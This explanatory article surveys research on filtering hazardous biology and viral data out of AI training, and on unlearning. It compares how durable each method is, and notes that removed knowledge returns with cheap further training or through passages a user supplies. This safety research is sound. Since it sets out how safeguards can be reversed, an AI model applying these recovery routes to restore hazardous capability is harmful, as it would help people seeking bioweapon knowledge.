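Researchers tested this on English and Spanish stories, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens. The proportion that leaked into other parameters was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

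On Wikipedia, the researchers compared their method with a narrow filter that removed only biology articles and a broad one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their method removed more knowledge of biology than either filter. On the related subjects, it did better than the broad filter but worse than the narrow one. The model had apparently learned some chemistry and medicine from articles that also contained biology, without keeping as much of the biology. The method needed 5 to 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general performance. The models were too small for a meaningful WMDP test, so the researchers judged them only on text prediction.

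The order of training data may also help to separate knowledge. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, one study found that training a model on one task before another produced separable circuits for the two, and that later refusal training was more precise.

### Viruses as a category

Some biological models learn from gene or protein sequences instead of text. Their developers can define a target by where a sequence comes from. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, report that the training data for the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The training data for the protein model ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins.

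Maiwald and colleagues tested this approach on protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They used a standard classification of organisms to define a series of increasingly narrow targets, starting with all viruses, then those that infect eukaryotes, then those that infect humans, and so on. They also defined one broader target, which added non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. A protein's origin determines whether it is viral, but a model can learn about viral proteins from similar non-viral ones.

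One of their tests measured how well a model ranked the effects of mutations on a protein, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect ranking. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins, without harming performance on other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the viral score rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, so filtering had a larger effect in larger models.

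Although the filtering targeted all viruses, its average effect hides large differences between families. Among the families with enough data, retroviruses accounted for about 78 per cent of the damage to the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences. For some other families, mutation scores hardly changed. The unfiltered models had performed best on retroviruses, so their performance there had the furthest to fall.

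Further training on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance, even in the largest model, for about $80 of computing.

### How long removal lasts

Knowledge that developers try to remove after training tends to return sooner than knowledge filtered out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal states when it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking initially worked slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions, but it failed rapidly under further training, even on harmless text unrelated to biology. That harmless text did not affect the filtered models. A company that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its own documents could therefore restore hazardous knowledge by accident.

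Two of the other studies used RMU, an unlearning method from the WMDP project. The table shows how much more training it took to restore the target than it took after unlearning.

| Study | Way of preventing learning | Compared with | Further training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Document filter | Circuit breaking | more than 10 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | Narrow article filter | RMU | 6.5 times |
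| Shilov and colleagues | Removable parameters | RMU | 7 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Document filter | RMU | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical tokens readable but not learned | RMU | 3 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical tokens replaced | RMU | 13 times |

Preventing the model from learning the target worked better every time, but the advantage of filtering documents ranged from a factor of 1.5 to more than 10. The studies differed in their models, subjects and measures of recovery, so the table doesn't establish a general ratio.

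Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing even the longest-lasting removal, the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, would take less than $100 of computing if suitable text were already available. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a short attack could probably run a longer one. They expect collecting the text to be the greater obstacle, since even WMDP, a fairly harmless substitute for the real hazard, was costly to produce. That is plausible for knowledge that few people have written down, but nobody has measured how much suitable text an attacker would need.

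It is also unclear whether removal lasts longer in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training, as a proportion of their original training, to regain the removed knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for predicting viral sequences, although their models all had the same amount of original training.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

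In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked why unlearned knowledge returns so easily. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until their outputs barely differed. They also trained a third model, starting from random parameters, to imitate the English-only model in the same way.

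All three now behaved alike, but when trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. The same thing happened when the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Matching a retrained model's outputs therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The formal definition behind the document view is stricter. It covers every property of a model, including how quickly it relearns, so by that definition the formerly bilingual model had not forgotten Korean.

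This result suggests a remedy: apply an ordinary unlearning method, then distil the unlearned model into a fresh one, which copies the behaviour without inheriting the old parameters. In the experiments, distilled models relearned the target much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The method also requires labelling less than 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering requires judging all of it.

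To save computing, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. If θ stands for its parameters and N for random noise, the damaged parameters are

$$\theta'=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N$$

where β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0, nothing changes, and with α = 1, only noise is left. More damage makes the removal last longer but requires more repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. It also made unlearning more durable on WMDP.

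Distillation cannot correct a badly chosen target, because the fresh model imitates whatever the unlearned model does. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the unlearned model with 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80 per cent after a better method. Distillation after RMU also gave a less durable result.

### When the user supplies the missing information

O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple version of Shumailov and colleagues' argument that users can supply what a model lacks. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked the filtered models to answer them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them.

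The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary, so this experiment mainly shows that the filtered models could still read. It doesn't show that they could help someone apply a paper in a laboratory, which would matter much more. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person who can find the passage with a search tool may gain little from a model that repeats it. A model would add more by finding relevant papers the person didn't know to look for, or by explaining how to use them.

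Circuit breaking made the models worse at answering even when they were given the summary, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages.

A model's ability to use supplied information can be an advantage for a developer that controls access to the model. The developer could give approved researchers a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else, without training a second model. Shilov and colleagues' method is another option. A single training run produces a model with the target knowledge, and the developer can then zero the reserved parameters to get a version without it.

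### What developers disclose

Some developers filter their own training data, but they publish few details. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in Fortune (2025), the company filtered the training data for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, to remove harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that large companies could easily run such experiments but were "incredibly secretive" about their training. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed several developers' statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how much it had removed or how it had judged the result.

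A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) noted that the documents published with models still often omitted how much data was filtered and how much computing the filtering used, which made comparison difficult. Outsiders would also need to know the developer's filtering rule, since a rule that removes 1 per cent of documents and one that removes 9 per cent could both count as filtering for biosecurity.

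Independent researchers have trouble filling this gap because they would have to train their own models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on training data as a powerful way to control what models can do, but also as expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results.

### A threshold as a definition

O'Brien and colleagues' classifier gave each document a score between 0 and 1. The filter removed about 5 per cent of the documents in the final training stage with a threshold of 0.0105, and about 2 per cent with a threshold of 0.5. The word list and the classifier were the same in both cases, so the threshold alone determined whether documents scoring between those two values counted as part of the target.

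A threshold also expresses a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Suppose that wrongly removing a harmless document has a cost of a and missing a harmful one has a cost of b. If p is the probability that the document is harmful, removing it is the better choice when

$$p\,b>(1-p)\,a,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{a}{a+b}$$

A threshold of 0.5 implies that missing a harmful document is as bad as removing a harmless one. At 0.0105, missing the harmful document is about 94 times as bad, and at Anthropic's threshold of 0.939, removing the harmless one is about 15 times as bad. These ratios hold only if the scores are accurate probabilities, which classifiers' scores often are not, so they do not show that one team was more cautious than the other. But because thresholds can differ this much, the claim "we removed hazardous biology" is incomplete without the threshold and a description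 of the documents on either side of it.

The researchers had practical reasons for their choices. Anthropic's team looked for a threshold that lowered hazardous scores without harming useful ones, while Rathi and Radford used the threshold at which their classifier performed best on labelled text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment would need precise boundaries for acceptable behaviour, but they used performance on WMDP as their target instead of trying to draw those boundaries.

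Ideally, Rathi and Radford would remove text that improves a dangerous ability, which fits the ability view, but their classifier selects text related to the field. It may therefore remove medical text that adds nothing to the ability and keep text from other subjects that adds a great deal. Lowering the threshold does not fully solve this, because when they filtered up to half of all tokens, the models got even worse at medicine but also got worse at everything else.

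The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. That fits the experiments described here, which all removed large areas such as medicine or the proteins of viruses. None of them tested whether a filter could remove only narrow, late-stage knowledge, which is the best candidate for removal on the ability view. It is also unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security.

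### What test scores measure

A model can score well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the facts. On the ordinary WMDP biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, well above chance. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false versions of biology papers, the filtered models' scores often rose. They suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

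A low test score is better evidence of lost facts than of lost ability. Rathi and Radford's document and token filters both brought scores on two medical exams close to chance. Yet the model trained with the document filter wrote much better answers to health questions than the token-filtered models did, a difference that did not show up in the exam scores.

The protein experiments show a similar gap between predicting data and performing a task. Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting viral sequences, but only the two largest became significantly worse at ranking the effects of mutations. Shilov and colleagues measured only text prediction, so their results establish even less about what someone could do with the model.

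None of these experiments measured uplift by comparing people's success at a safe substitute task with and without the model.

### How to state what has been removed

A developer who claims to have removed a capability should name the target, the inferences users may still be able to make, and the test. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* targeted what the model would have learned from documents containing at least two of 6,178 terms. The model may still work out some of this from the remaining documents or from passages that a user supplies. *Deep Ignorance* tested the model with two sets of questions about facts adjacent to the real hazard, and repeated the tests after further training.

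Stated this way, the claim is that the model can recall far fewer of those facts, and that restoring them takes more than ten times as much further training as after circuit breaking. The experiments support this well, but they do not show that the model cannot help someone build a biological weapon. No one tested that ability, and the model can still use hazardous information that a user provides.
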